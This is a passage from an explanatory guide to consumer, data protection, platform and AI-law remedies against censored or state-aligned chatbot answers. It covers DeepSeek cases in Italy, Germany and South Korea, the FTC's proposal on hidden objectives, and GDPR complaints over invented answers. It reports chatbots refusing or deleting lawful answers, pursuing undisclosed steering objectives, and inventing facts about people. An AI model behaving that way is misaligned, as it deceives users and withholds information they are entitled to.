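The AGCM defined hallucinations broadly, as answers containing inaccurate, misleading or invented information. Some state-aligned answers fit that definition. Pan and Xu, for example, received an answer from a Chinese model describing the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. A user could have reported that answer as misinformation without proving a political cause. Refusals don't fit the definition, and an accurate answer that leaves out the main facts would fit only if the authority found it misleading.

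The more useful part of the case is the AGCM's argument that people need to know about hallucinations to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors. All chatbots hallucinate, so a general warning does little to distinguish them. Political censorship varies much more between services. If information about hallucinations is essential to the choice, information about censorship should be too, at least for anyone who uses a chatbot to follow the news or study history.

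DeepSeek could argue that censorship wouldn't change an average consumer's decision, which is the test under European consumer law, because the average user may care more about homework or programming than about Chinese politics. It could also argue that people already expect a Chinese service to follow Chinese law, since its refusals made headlines around the world. Proving that a service censors its answers would also take repeated tests, which is more work than the AGCM needed to establish that a warning was missing by looking at a few web pages.

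The outcome is also a weak precedent. The AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement, so it never had to defend its reasoning in court, and another authority is free to disagree.

A complaint about censorship should therefore propose the commitment the user wants. DeepSeek's existing promise to favour authoritative sources might not change its answers about Tiananmen, because the decision does not define "authoritative" and the developer could apply the term to Chinese state media. A better commitment would name the subjects that the service restricts. The company could also switch off its political filters for Italian users, although the Chinese authorities might not allow it. DeepSeek has already agreed to recognise Italian internet addresses to show the right terms, so it would struggle to claim that it cannot treat those users differently.

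### What consumers and consumer groups can claim in the EU

The AGCM can stop a practice and fine a company, but it does not award compensation. EU law lets consumers bring some claims themselves, under their own country's rules. No such claim appears to have led to a ruling on political refusals or slant in a chatbot.

The first comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU law behind the Italian articles. Since 2022, member states have had to give people harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. Someone who bought a subscription to research Chinese politics could ask for part of the price back. A person using the free version would have to show some other loss, which is difficult when the harm is a missing answer.

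The Digital Content Directive offers a better chance of changing the answers themselves. It covers paid digital services and many free ones that collect personal data. A service must have the qualities that people can reasonably expect from its type, which depends partly on the company's public statements. If the service falls short, the company must normally fix it. If the company fails to, or if a fix is impossible or disproportionately expensive, the customer can cancel or, for a paid service, get a price reduction.

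A user could argue that a research assistant that deletes its own answers about the 1989 crackdown falls short of normal quality. The company could fix a filter more easily than a slant in the model's weights, which it might argue would be disproportionately expensive to correct. A warning banner would not be a complete defence, because the directive excuses a departure from normal quality only if the company specifically told the customer about it and the customer expressly and separately accepted it when making the contract. However, the directive generally excludes free open-source software, so someone who downloads open weights would probably have no claim.

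Consumer organisations can use the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. An organisation approved by a member state can ask a court or authority to stop an unlawful practice for everyone, without showing that any particular consumer lost money. It can also seek refunds or repairs on behalf of a group. These actions suit censorship better than individual claims do, because many people may get slanted answers but few lose enough money to justify a lawsuit. A user with good test results could offer them to such an organisation.

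### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply this standard to AI companies with hidden political aims, and voted 2–0 to seek comments on it (FTC, 2026). The statement originated in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which President Trump directed the commission to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". Its main target is a Colorado law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. According to Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards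 may run afoul of consumer law*, the commission's position is that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be violating federal law.

The FTC quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and concludes that the companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output within technical and financial limits. It also regards accuracy as an unspoken aim of many requests, in a passage quoted in a comment by TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group. On this argument, customers can reasonably expect a chatbot to pursue that aim, and a company deceives them if it deliberately steers answers towards another objective without telling them.

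The company's motive for steering a model makes no difference. According to the law firm Steptoe, the motives the FTC lists include a developer's own policy preferences and public pressure over politically sensitive answers.

The FTC excludes hallucinations that come from the limits of the technology. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC also exempts some refusals. A company may refuse to produce content that the US Constitution does not protect, and may limit its model for cybersecurity reasons.

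The Italian authority acted against errors that the FTC would not pursue. Censorship is usually deliberate, so it fits the American theory better than the Italian one.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not in force, however. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. It would set out for companies how the FTC interprets existing law, and the commission would still have to persuade a court to accept that interpretation. The law firm BCLP calls a policy statement the least binding mechanism the commission has.

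### Applying the proposal to a foreign censorship law

Suppose an American pays for a chatbot that its Chinese developer advertises as an accurate research assistant. A hidden filter blocks questions about the 1989 crackdown because Chinese rules require it. The advertisement is a representation, and the company's silence about the filter is an omission.

The exemption for refusals would not help the developer, because an account of the killings is lawful speech in the United States. Complying with Chinese law would also be a weak defense, because if a company cannot defend hidden steering by citing a Colorado statute, it is unlikely to succeed by citing a Chinese one.

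The developer's better defence would be that reasonable Americans know what to expect from a Chinese chatbot. This might work for DeepSeek's own app, which is famous for its refusals, but it would fail for an American-branded travel assistant that runs on Qwen. The developer could also argue that the filter is immaterial because it affects few conversations. That argument would be strong against a programmer but weak against a customer who bought the service to study modern China.

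Much depends on how the state's influence got into the answer:

| Cause of the contested answer | How a complaint would probably fare under the FTC's theory |
| --- | --- |
| A filter or system prompt that blocks subjects restricted in China | Well, because the company chose to steer the answers |
| Post-training on approved answers | Well, if investigators can obtain the instructions behind them |
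| State media in the training data | Poorly, because the company may not have intended the slant |
| A Chinese model inside an American company's product | Unclear, because the company may not know about the slant but is responsible for its own advertising |

The same distinction applies to American models. If Google had told its trainers to avoid criticism of the Thai king and kept this from users, Gemini 3 Pro's refusals would be hidden steering, whereas refusals that were an unintended result of training would look more like a technical fault. A user cannot tell which it was, but the FTC might be able to, because it can demand internal documents from companies it investigates.

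The proposal's main gap is that it does not address foreign influence that no company chose. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the statement, asks the FTC to close this gap by recognising that a company may deceive consumers if it fails to disclose an adversarial government's influence on its model's answers. A company that advertises accuracy would keep records of its main data sources to back up the claim. It would also have to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from such a government, much as people who endorse a product must disclose that its maker paid them.

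FDD supports the request by citing a Pew Research Center study as evidence that users rarely check sources. People in the study who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked on one of its sources 1% of the time.

A label would be practical when a chatbot searches the web and cites a state news agency. It would be much less reliable for material learned in training, because most of the state media text that Waight and colleagues found came from sites other than the state media's own, and a model cannot identify which documents led to a particular sentence. FDD's proposal also covers only adversaries of the United States, so it would not help a user who objects to slanted answers about an American ally.

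### How a notice could end the case

Under the FTC's proposal, companies could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that their product is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect" (quoted in Compliance Alliance, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice would have to be prominent, and more prominent the further the product departs from what people expect.

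A Chinese developer could probably meet this test with a short notice above the chat window saying, "This service follows Chinese law on political content. It may refuse to answer or may give only the official position." A customer who read that and kept using the service would struggle to claim they had been deceived. Even with the notice, the filter would still delete answers about Tiananmen and the model would describe Taiwan as part of China.

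The notice would have some value because people would know to look elsewhere for certain subjects. It would be far more useful than Italy's warning that answers may be inaccurate, which doesn't indicate where the errors lie. It might also push the company to make a real change, since few American businesses would want such a line in their own apps. A deployer might prefer to replace the model. The Chinese developer has less freedom, and might find even the notice awkward to publish and withdraw from the market instead, although that is a guess.

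Users should therefore say in their complaint which result they want. Someone who asks only for honest labelling may get only a label. Someone who wants the missing facts restored should explain why a label would not be enough, perhaps because the company sells the product to schools whose pupils cannot choose another. The company has no duty under the FTC's deception theory to grant that request.

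### The dispute over the proposal

Some critics of the proposal accept much of its premise. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue unexpected aims. He also agrees that neither a good motive nor fine print excuses deception. The commission need not ban any viewpoint, since a company can comply by telling the truth about its product. These are good reasons to apply ordinary deception law to a secret censorship filter.

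One objection is that the FTC assumes too much when it treats puffery as a promise. Puffery is vague praise, such as "like an expert in your pocket", that the law does not expect anyone to take literally. Sayyed argues that the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence that each company's customers read a specific promise into such slogans.

The FTC cites a figure suggesting that people accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on chatbots, but it is weak evidence of what they believe the developers are aiming for. It is also in tension with the FTC's concession that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

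A complaint about state censorship can avoid part of this problem by citing a specific claim instead of a slogan. If a company has said that its chatbot gives complete or neutral answers on world affairs, the user can quote that statement alongside the chatbot's refusals to answer.

The commission also lacks an agreed measure of accuracy. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a joint comment by the civil liberties and consumer groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that the FTC has no neutral version of a language model to restore, because post-training always involves choices about values. Sayyed adds that a request for advice about a marriage has no correct answer, though a factual question may. He would limit the policy to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed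 a stated constraint or avoided specified data.

This objection is strong against the general policy but much weaker against a censorship filter. An investigator can establish that a service blocks any question containing certain words without deciding what counts as true. Reframing is harder to prove, since even experts often disagree about it. A user who complains to the FTC should therefore start with blocked and deleted answers, or with invented facts, and raise tone later.

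Critics also object to the FTC's examples. The agency warns about companies that pursue "equity" or try to correct "historical injustices", and Sayyed notes that all its illustrations point in the same political direction. The exempted refusals get no comparable scrutiny, although a hidden safety rule can block a user's request as much as a hidden political one. He thinks the commission should apply the same test to every undisclosed objective. A foreign censorship case would let it show that it can look beyond domestic politics, but the proposal does not commit it to bringing one.

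The civil liberties groups worry most that the government would become the judge of truth. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency deciding which newspapers had put ideology ahead of accuracy and making them print a disclaimer. A future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Because the standard is so vague, the groups expect companies to avoid anything that might violate it, and they call this a recipe for jawboning, or informal government pressure on speech. They also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment, which is a question for the courts. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) make the related argument that replacing many state regulators with one federal regulator does not help if the result still burdens expression.

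The FTC could itself become a source of state influence on AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy should advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. If companies changed their models' answers about race or history to satisfy the commission, those answers would become state-aligned in the same sense as Qwen's answers about Taiwan, even if the pressure was much lighter.

Requiring companies to disclose facts carries less of this risk. The three groups suggest that Congress or the states might lawfully require companies to publish system prompts or standard descriptions of their models, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. A notice that a filter blocks certain subjects to comply with a particular law would also be factual. But a company required to declare that it puts ideology before accuracy would be describing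 itself in the government's terms.

### Reporting a company to the FTC

Anyone can report a company to the FTC at ReportFraud.ftc.gov. The commission uses these reports to spot patterns and choose investigations, but does not resolve individual complaints. A short report works best if it puts the company's claim next to the test results and explains what the customer paid or decided because of the claim.

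The FTC's existing cases are a better model for such a report than the proposed statement. The commission has acted against DoNotPay over a "robot lawyer" and against Workado over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, in each case challenging a specific claim about what the product could do. Free Press (2026), another opponent of the proposal, accepts that the FTC should pursue deceptive claims about verifiable performance. A claim that a chatbot is "uncensored" would suit this approach because a user can test it in an afternoon. Perplexity's compressed version of R1 1776 might have been such a case if the company had not fixed it.

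A report seems unlikely to lead to action. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the FTC appears to have largely stopped bringing cases about the capabilities of AI products. It even reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, a writing assistant that it had accused in 2024 of generating detailed reviews with invented content.

### State attorneys general and the Missouri letters

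Every American state has its own law against deceptive business practices, which its attorney general can enforce. Missouri has tried to use such a law against political answers from chatbots. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three of them put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how they shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though, according to press reports, its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents.

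The investigation does not appear to have led to a finding, a lawsuit or a settlement, and none of the four companies is known to have changed an answer because of it. Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI.

The legal theory was weak because a ranking of presidents from best to worst is an opinion, and deception law deals mainly with claims that can be proven false. The letters could still put pressure on the companies, since answering a demand for internal records takes time and money whether or not a case follows. They also came from an elected Republican on behalf of a Republican president. An attorney general is likely to take more interest in a censorship complaint that suits their politics. A narrow request, such as asking the official to find out whether a company runs an undisclosed filter, is safer than asking for a particular answer.

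### Suing under state consumer law

Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, because only the commission can enforce Section 5. Nearly all states let consumers sue under their own laws, but the conditions differ:

| Place | Who can sue over a deceptive practice | What a court can award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri | Someone who bought or leased the product, mainly for personal or household use, and lost money or property | Damages and court orders |
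| California, under its Unfair Competition Law | Someone who lost money or property because of the practice | Repayment and court orders |
| New York | Anyone the practice injured | Actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and court orders |
| Washington, D.C. | Consumers, and also non-profit groups acting for consumers or the public | Damages, fixed sums per violation and court orders |

A paying subscriber has a much stronger case than someone using a free app. The subscriber can argue that the service was worth less than its price, or that a truthful description would have led them to buy a different one. A free user has lost time and perhaps some personal data, which courts often do not count as money or property. Even in New York, where the law does not require a purchase, a user has to show some injury beyond the deception itself.

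Court orders matter more than damages to users who want a model's answers to change, because a subscription costs little and a refund doesn't change the model. A judge who found a company's advertising deceptive could order the company to stop making the claim or add a disclosure, but it could usually comply without changing the model. The District of Columbia's law may be the most practical for an advocacy group, because the group can sue on the public's behalf and rely on its own tests.

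## Complaining to data protection, platform and AI regulators

Someone who uses a free chatbot can complain to data protection, platform and AI regulators as easily as a subscriber can, because these complaints, unlike most consumer claims, do not depend on a purchase or a measurable loss. The EU has a law in each of these fields, but none treats a politically censored answer as an infringement in itself. The user has to show that the company broke some other duty, and the regulator will normally correct only that breach.

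| EU law | Who can complain, and to whom | Duty that comes closest to covering a censored answer | What the regulator can impose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The person whose data the company uses, or a non-profit acting for them, to a national data protection authority | Keeping personal data accurate | Correction, deletion, a ban on using the data, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
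| Digital Services Act (DSA) | A user of the service, or a body acting for them, to the national Digital Services Coordinator | Explaining restrictions; for the largest services, assessing risks to freedom of information | An end to the breach, fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone, to a national market surveillance authority | Not using manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Correction or withdrawal of the system, fines |
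| AI Act, Article 89 | A company that builds on a general-purpose model, to the EU's AI Office | Documenting the model's capabilities and limits | Compliance measures, withdrawal of the model, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The fastest result so far came from a complaint about a privacy policy. On 28 January 2025, the Italian consumer association Altroconsumo and its international group, Euroconsumers, wrote to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025) listed six problems with DeepSeek. The company stored data in China without mentioning safeguards, gave no clear legal basis for using the data, and said too little about how long it kept the data, whether it profiled users, how they could exercise their rights and how it checked their age. The groups asked for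 a temporary restriction and a warning or reprimand, and did not mention censorship.

The Garante sent DeepSeek a request for information the same day. *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, a law firm's account by D'Ottavio, presents Altroconsumo's complaint as the start of the case. The order that followed does not mention Altroconsumo, and the Garante may already have noticed the app, which was at the top of the download charts. The complaint probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

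DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the website still worked and registered users could log in. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives reasons that largely match Altroconsumo's: an incomplete privacy policy, no specific legal basis, storage in China and no representative in the EU. It adds that DeepSeek had not answered the authority's main questions.

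Altroconsumo had asked for a temporary restriction, and within two days the Garante imposed a "definitive" one. The Garante could confirm much of the complaint by reading DeepSeek's privacy policy, which is much easier than proving censorship.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek then left Italy and came back, partly because the app, the website and the order followed separate timelines. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the day before the order. The Garante's president said he did not know whether this "was down to us or not", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2025). DeepSeek later told Italy's competition authority that it had withdrawn the app voluntarily.

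The website was still reachable on the day of the order. The competition authority (AGCM) says it was also working on 10 December 2025, when its staff asked the chatbot "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") and got a friendly reply in Italian. Six days later the AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments on warnings about false answers, which were based on the assumption that Italians would keep using the site.

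*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force in late January 2026. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a July 2026 summary of the Garante's annual report, lists the order and does not mention that the authority had lifted it. DeepSeek's return to Italy therefore has no clear date. Its website was available there while the order forbade the company to process Italian users' data.

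OpenAI responded differently when the Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023. The company added privacy notices and a way to keep conversations out of training, and the authority lifted the ban within weeks. DeepSeek has no office in Europe and little business there to lose, so the Garante had less influence over it.

Consumer groups in Belgium, Portugal and Spain also complained about DeepSeek to their national authorities. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis got a more concrete result. On 30 January 2025 it asked the Greek authority to investigate, and on 21 May the authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. A week later, the company appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Users in the EU can now send requests about their data to a European address, though not complaints about what the chatbot leaves out.

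### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through Apple and Google, which do have offices in the EU. In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to either stop sending users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or remove its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp's office decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

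On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone send such a notice to a service that stores content for others, and the service must then decide what to do. Both companies refused to block the app. The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announces a further complaint through the companies' internal procedures, with an out-of-court dispute body as a possible next step. The app was still in the German app stores in January 2026.

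Kamp's legal argument is open to dispute. The GDPR restricts "transfers" of data to other countries, but EU guidance says that a foreign company collecting data directly from a user is not making a transfer in this sense. Christakis and Raj therefore think Berlin relied on the wrong provision, although DeepSeek would still have to keep the data secure and explain how it uses them. *From Transfers to Takedowns*, from the think tank Cross-Border Data Forum, objects that app stores would have to judge complicated legal disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

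A user could send Apple or Google the same kind of notice and use the same complaint procedure if they rejected it. But the notice has to explain why the content is illegal. A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is not illegal in Germany, so a notice about censorship alone would fail even if Berlin's argument about data were right.

### South Korea's suspension of downloads

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission contacted the company soon after the app's launch there in January 2025 and found that it was passing data to other businesses. The text of users' prompts, for example, went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. At the commission's request, DeepSeek withdrew the app from the Korean stores on 15 February. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to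 privacy concerns* (2025) describes this as a temporary pause while the company worked with the authorities. People who already had the app could keep using it.

DeepSeek said it had shared the data for security and to improve the service. It introduced age checks during the inspection and blocked new transfers from 10 April. Two weeks later, the commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a Korean representative and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official correction order.

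Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reports that the app returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The accounts may differ because they describe different times, since DeepSeek had 60 days to report on what it had done.

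Christakis and Raj attribute the better result in Korea to the commission's record of tough enforcement and DeepSeek's greater interest in the market. The commission also set conditions that the company could meet without consulting the Chinese government. DeepSeek would have found it much harder to accept an order to let its model answer freely about Taiwan.

In February 2025 South Korea's intelligence agency complained that DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese. The country's privacy commission issued recommendations that concerned personal data and did not address that complaint.

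None of the actions in Italy, Germany and South Korea is known to have changed a model's answer to a political question. DeepSeek's models still refused many critical requests in the Oversight Board's tests of March 2026, although the Board reached them through a cloud host rather than the app or website. The regulators had not asked for different answers, and there is no reason to think a Korean privacy policy would produce them.

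Data protection law may be more useful for gathering evidence. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, usually within a month. This should include their saved conversations, and might include any label the service attached to their account after a sensitive question. Under the Chinese standard for AI services, providers should suspend users who persist with forbidden questions, so a company may well keep such records. A user in the EU could ask DeepSeek's representative for these records specifically.

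### When a false answer breaches the GDPR

The GDPR regulates some AI answers because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase false data. People can demand that a company correct false information about them and, depending on what the data is used for, fill in missing information.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this rule against ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that the chatbot kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. The case moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in March 2025.

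That month noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation. noyb still asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, because the information might remain in the model's weights.

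The same rule could apply to a state-aligned answer about a living person. Suppose a chatbot tells users that a Uyghur campaigner living in Munich is a terrorist, in line with a Chinese government statement. The campaigner could ask the developer for a correction and, if it refused, complain to the Bavarian authority. If the chatbot described the campaigner's convictions in China but left out that they were for peaceful speech, the campaigner could argue that the data were incomplete, though that argument appears to be untested.

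A warning label would be a weaker defence against a data protection complaint than it might be under consumer law. The task force that EU data protection authorities set up to examine ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that telling users about possible errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. This helps someone who wants the answer corrected.

However, the rule covers only a small part of state-aligned behaviour. It protects the person described, so a reader who gets a false answer about someone else normally has no right to have it corrected. It does not protect the dead, so it does not apply to the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. It also does not cover statements about events or territories, such as the claim that Taiwan belongs to China. A refusal to discuss a dissident is also hard to challenge, because it contains no inaccurate statement.

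Another risk is that the developer will respond by blocking the person's name, which OpenAI had described as the only technical option in the date-of-birth case. For a campaigner whom a government wants people to forget, a block would replace a false answer with no answer. The complaint should therefore ask for accurate information and explain why a block would not be an acceptable correction.

### When a chatbot falls under the Digital Services Act

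The DSA regulates intermediary services, such as social networks and search engines, which carry, store or help people find information that others provide. A chatbot that answers only from its training does not fit easily into this category. One that searches the web fits better, and the preamble to the AI Act says it may qualify. A chatbot can also fall under the DSA as part of a larger platform, as Grok does when it posts on X.

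Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, takes the broad view that the DSA covers DeepSeek because it works as a search engine. In its 2025 dispute with the competition authority, AGCom reserved the right to act on any breach of the DSA. It cited the duties to explain a service's terms clearly and not to deceive or manipulate users, both of which could be relevant to hidden censorship.

The AGCM found this reasoning incomplete. In its response, it cited a test in which it typed the same greeting into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek simply made conversation. The AGCM also noted that even with the search button on, the model answers from its training when a question does not need the web. Finally, it pointed out that AGCom had applied the definition in the wrong order. Under the DSA, a service must already be an intermediary before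 it can count as a search engine, so calling DeepSeek a search engine does not prove that the DSA applies.

A user who wants to rely on the DSA should test the chatbot with web search switched on and save the sources it shows. An answer that cites only Chinese state media, or omits a source that the search found, is a better basis for a complaint than one the model generated without searching.

Article 53 of the Digital Services Act lets a user complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country, which in Italy is AGCom. If the company has its EU base elsewhere, the coordinator can pass the complaint on to the authority there. The user has a right to be heard and to be told the status of the complaint, but the coordinator does not have to obtain a remedy for them.

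A user could base a complaint on Article 14, which requires an intermediary to explain in its terms how it restricts information that users provide, and to respect their fundamental rights when it applies those restrictions. The user could argue that a filter restricts such information when it blocks a question about the 1989 crackdown. The argument is weaker when the model refuses or reframes the question, because the user did not provide the model's answer. Even a successful complaint might lead only to a clearer description of the filter.

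The largest services have duties that are more relevant to this problem. Once a platform or search engine has more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the European Commission can designate it as "very large". The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses to freedom of expression and information, media pluralism and public debate. A systematic failure to provide lawful information about a government could plausibly count as such a risk. The Commission supervises these duties and could demand changes to the service's design as well as its terms.

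OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A user can check the Commission's public list of designated services before writing a complaint. DeepSeek is less likely to reach the threshold because regulatory pressure has helped keep its market share low in Western countries. The duties most relevant to political censorship may therefore apply to ChatGPT before DeepSeek, the chatbot best known for such censorship.

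### Poland's complaint and the Grok proceedings

In July 2025 Grok posted vulgar insults about several Polish politicians on X, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would report the chatbot to the European Commission and ask it to investigate. Turkey's courts had taken the more drastic step of blocking posts over similar insults that week.

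This complaint and the one about Gemini's description of Narendra Modi both came from governments whose leaders a chatbot had offended. A user could ask the Commission to investigate a chatbot that refuses to criticise a leader, but would have much less influence than a government.

The Commission asked X about Grok later that year, including about the chatbot's antisemitic posts. By the time it opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, the main concern had become users getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The Commission said it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced such risks before it introduced Grok's features. It also extended an earlier investigation of X's recommendation system to cover the company's switch to one based on Grok.

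The proceedings help other complainants because they treat a chatbot's output on a very large platform as something the platform has to assess, but they do not make political slant an infringement. The images raised questions about illegal content, whereas a flattering answer about a president is usually lawful. A complaint about such an answer would have to rely on the broader duty to protect freedom of information and public debate, and show that the problem was systematic.

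### What the AI Act lets users complain about

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products meet EU rules. The complainant does not have to be a customer or show harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not guarantee the complainant an investigation or a decision.

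Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as a decision on a loan or a job application. They can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. A chatbot's refusal to discuss Taiwan is not such a decision, so Article 86 does not entitle the user to an explanation of it.

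Article 89 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It gives "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on these models, the right to complain to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The complaint must identify the model's developer, describe the facts and name the provision the developer has allegedly broken. Ordinary users have no equivalent right.

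Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority that receives a user's Article 85 complaint about a model's documentation cannot itself act against the developer. The AI Office can also supervise a chatbot when the same company developed both the chatbot and its model. Users can always send the AI Office evidence, but only companies can use the formal complaint route. A traveller who gets the Chinese government's official position from a European booking assistant would therefore do better to persuade the booking company to complain.

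That company would have a plausible argument, because developers must give downstream providers enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to refuse or distort answers about China is a limitation that a travel company or a school publisher would want to know about. But the Act exempts many free, open-weight models from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The exemption may cover some of the Chinese models that European companies are most likely to download.

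Developers of open-weight models must still publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission's template includes a list of the most heavily used web domains, which could show whether a developer took much material from state media sites. The list would not reveal state media text copied onto other sites, which made up most of what Waight and colleagues found.

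The Act's ban on manipulation would probably be hard to use in a complaint about a slanted answer. It forbids AI systems that use deceptive or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A user would have to identify a decision that the answer changed and the harm that followed. Someone misled about what happened in 1989 will struggle to show either. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, but the code is voluntary, and no large Chinese developer had signed it by August 2025.

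Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and request corrections. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or fine its developer. By early December these powers had been in force for only four months, too short to show how the Office will treat complaints from companies, let alone evidence from users. Withdrawing a model would also do little for a user who wanted a fuller answer from it.

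### The United Kingdom and South Korea

Britain has no general AI law. If a chatbot makes false statements about someone, that person can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office under an accuracy rule much like the EU's. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share what they generate. The Act's main duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, so a lawful but censored answer would not normally breach them. Ofcom uses complaints to decide what to investigate, but does not settle individual cases.

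South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label its output. Large foreign providers must also appoint a local representative. The science ministry can investigate after a complaint and order a company to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The Act has no rule on political balance, so the ministry could order DeepSeek to label an answer about kimchi as AI-generated but could not order it to change the answer.

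## Going to court

Regulators can usually correct only breaches in their own field, but a court can forbid a company to let its AI repeat a particular statement. German courts have done this at least twice, both times for organisations that an AI had described falsely. The Americans who sued Baidu and Tencent over censorship on China's behalf have not won anything comparable.

### What a claimant has to show

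A claimant first needs standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute. American federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is a weak injury, because the user can get an answer from another chatbot in seconds.

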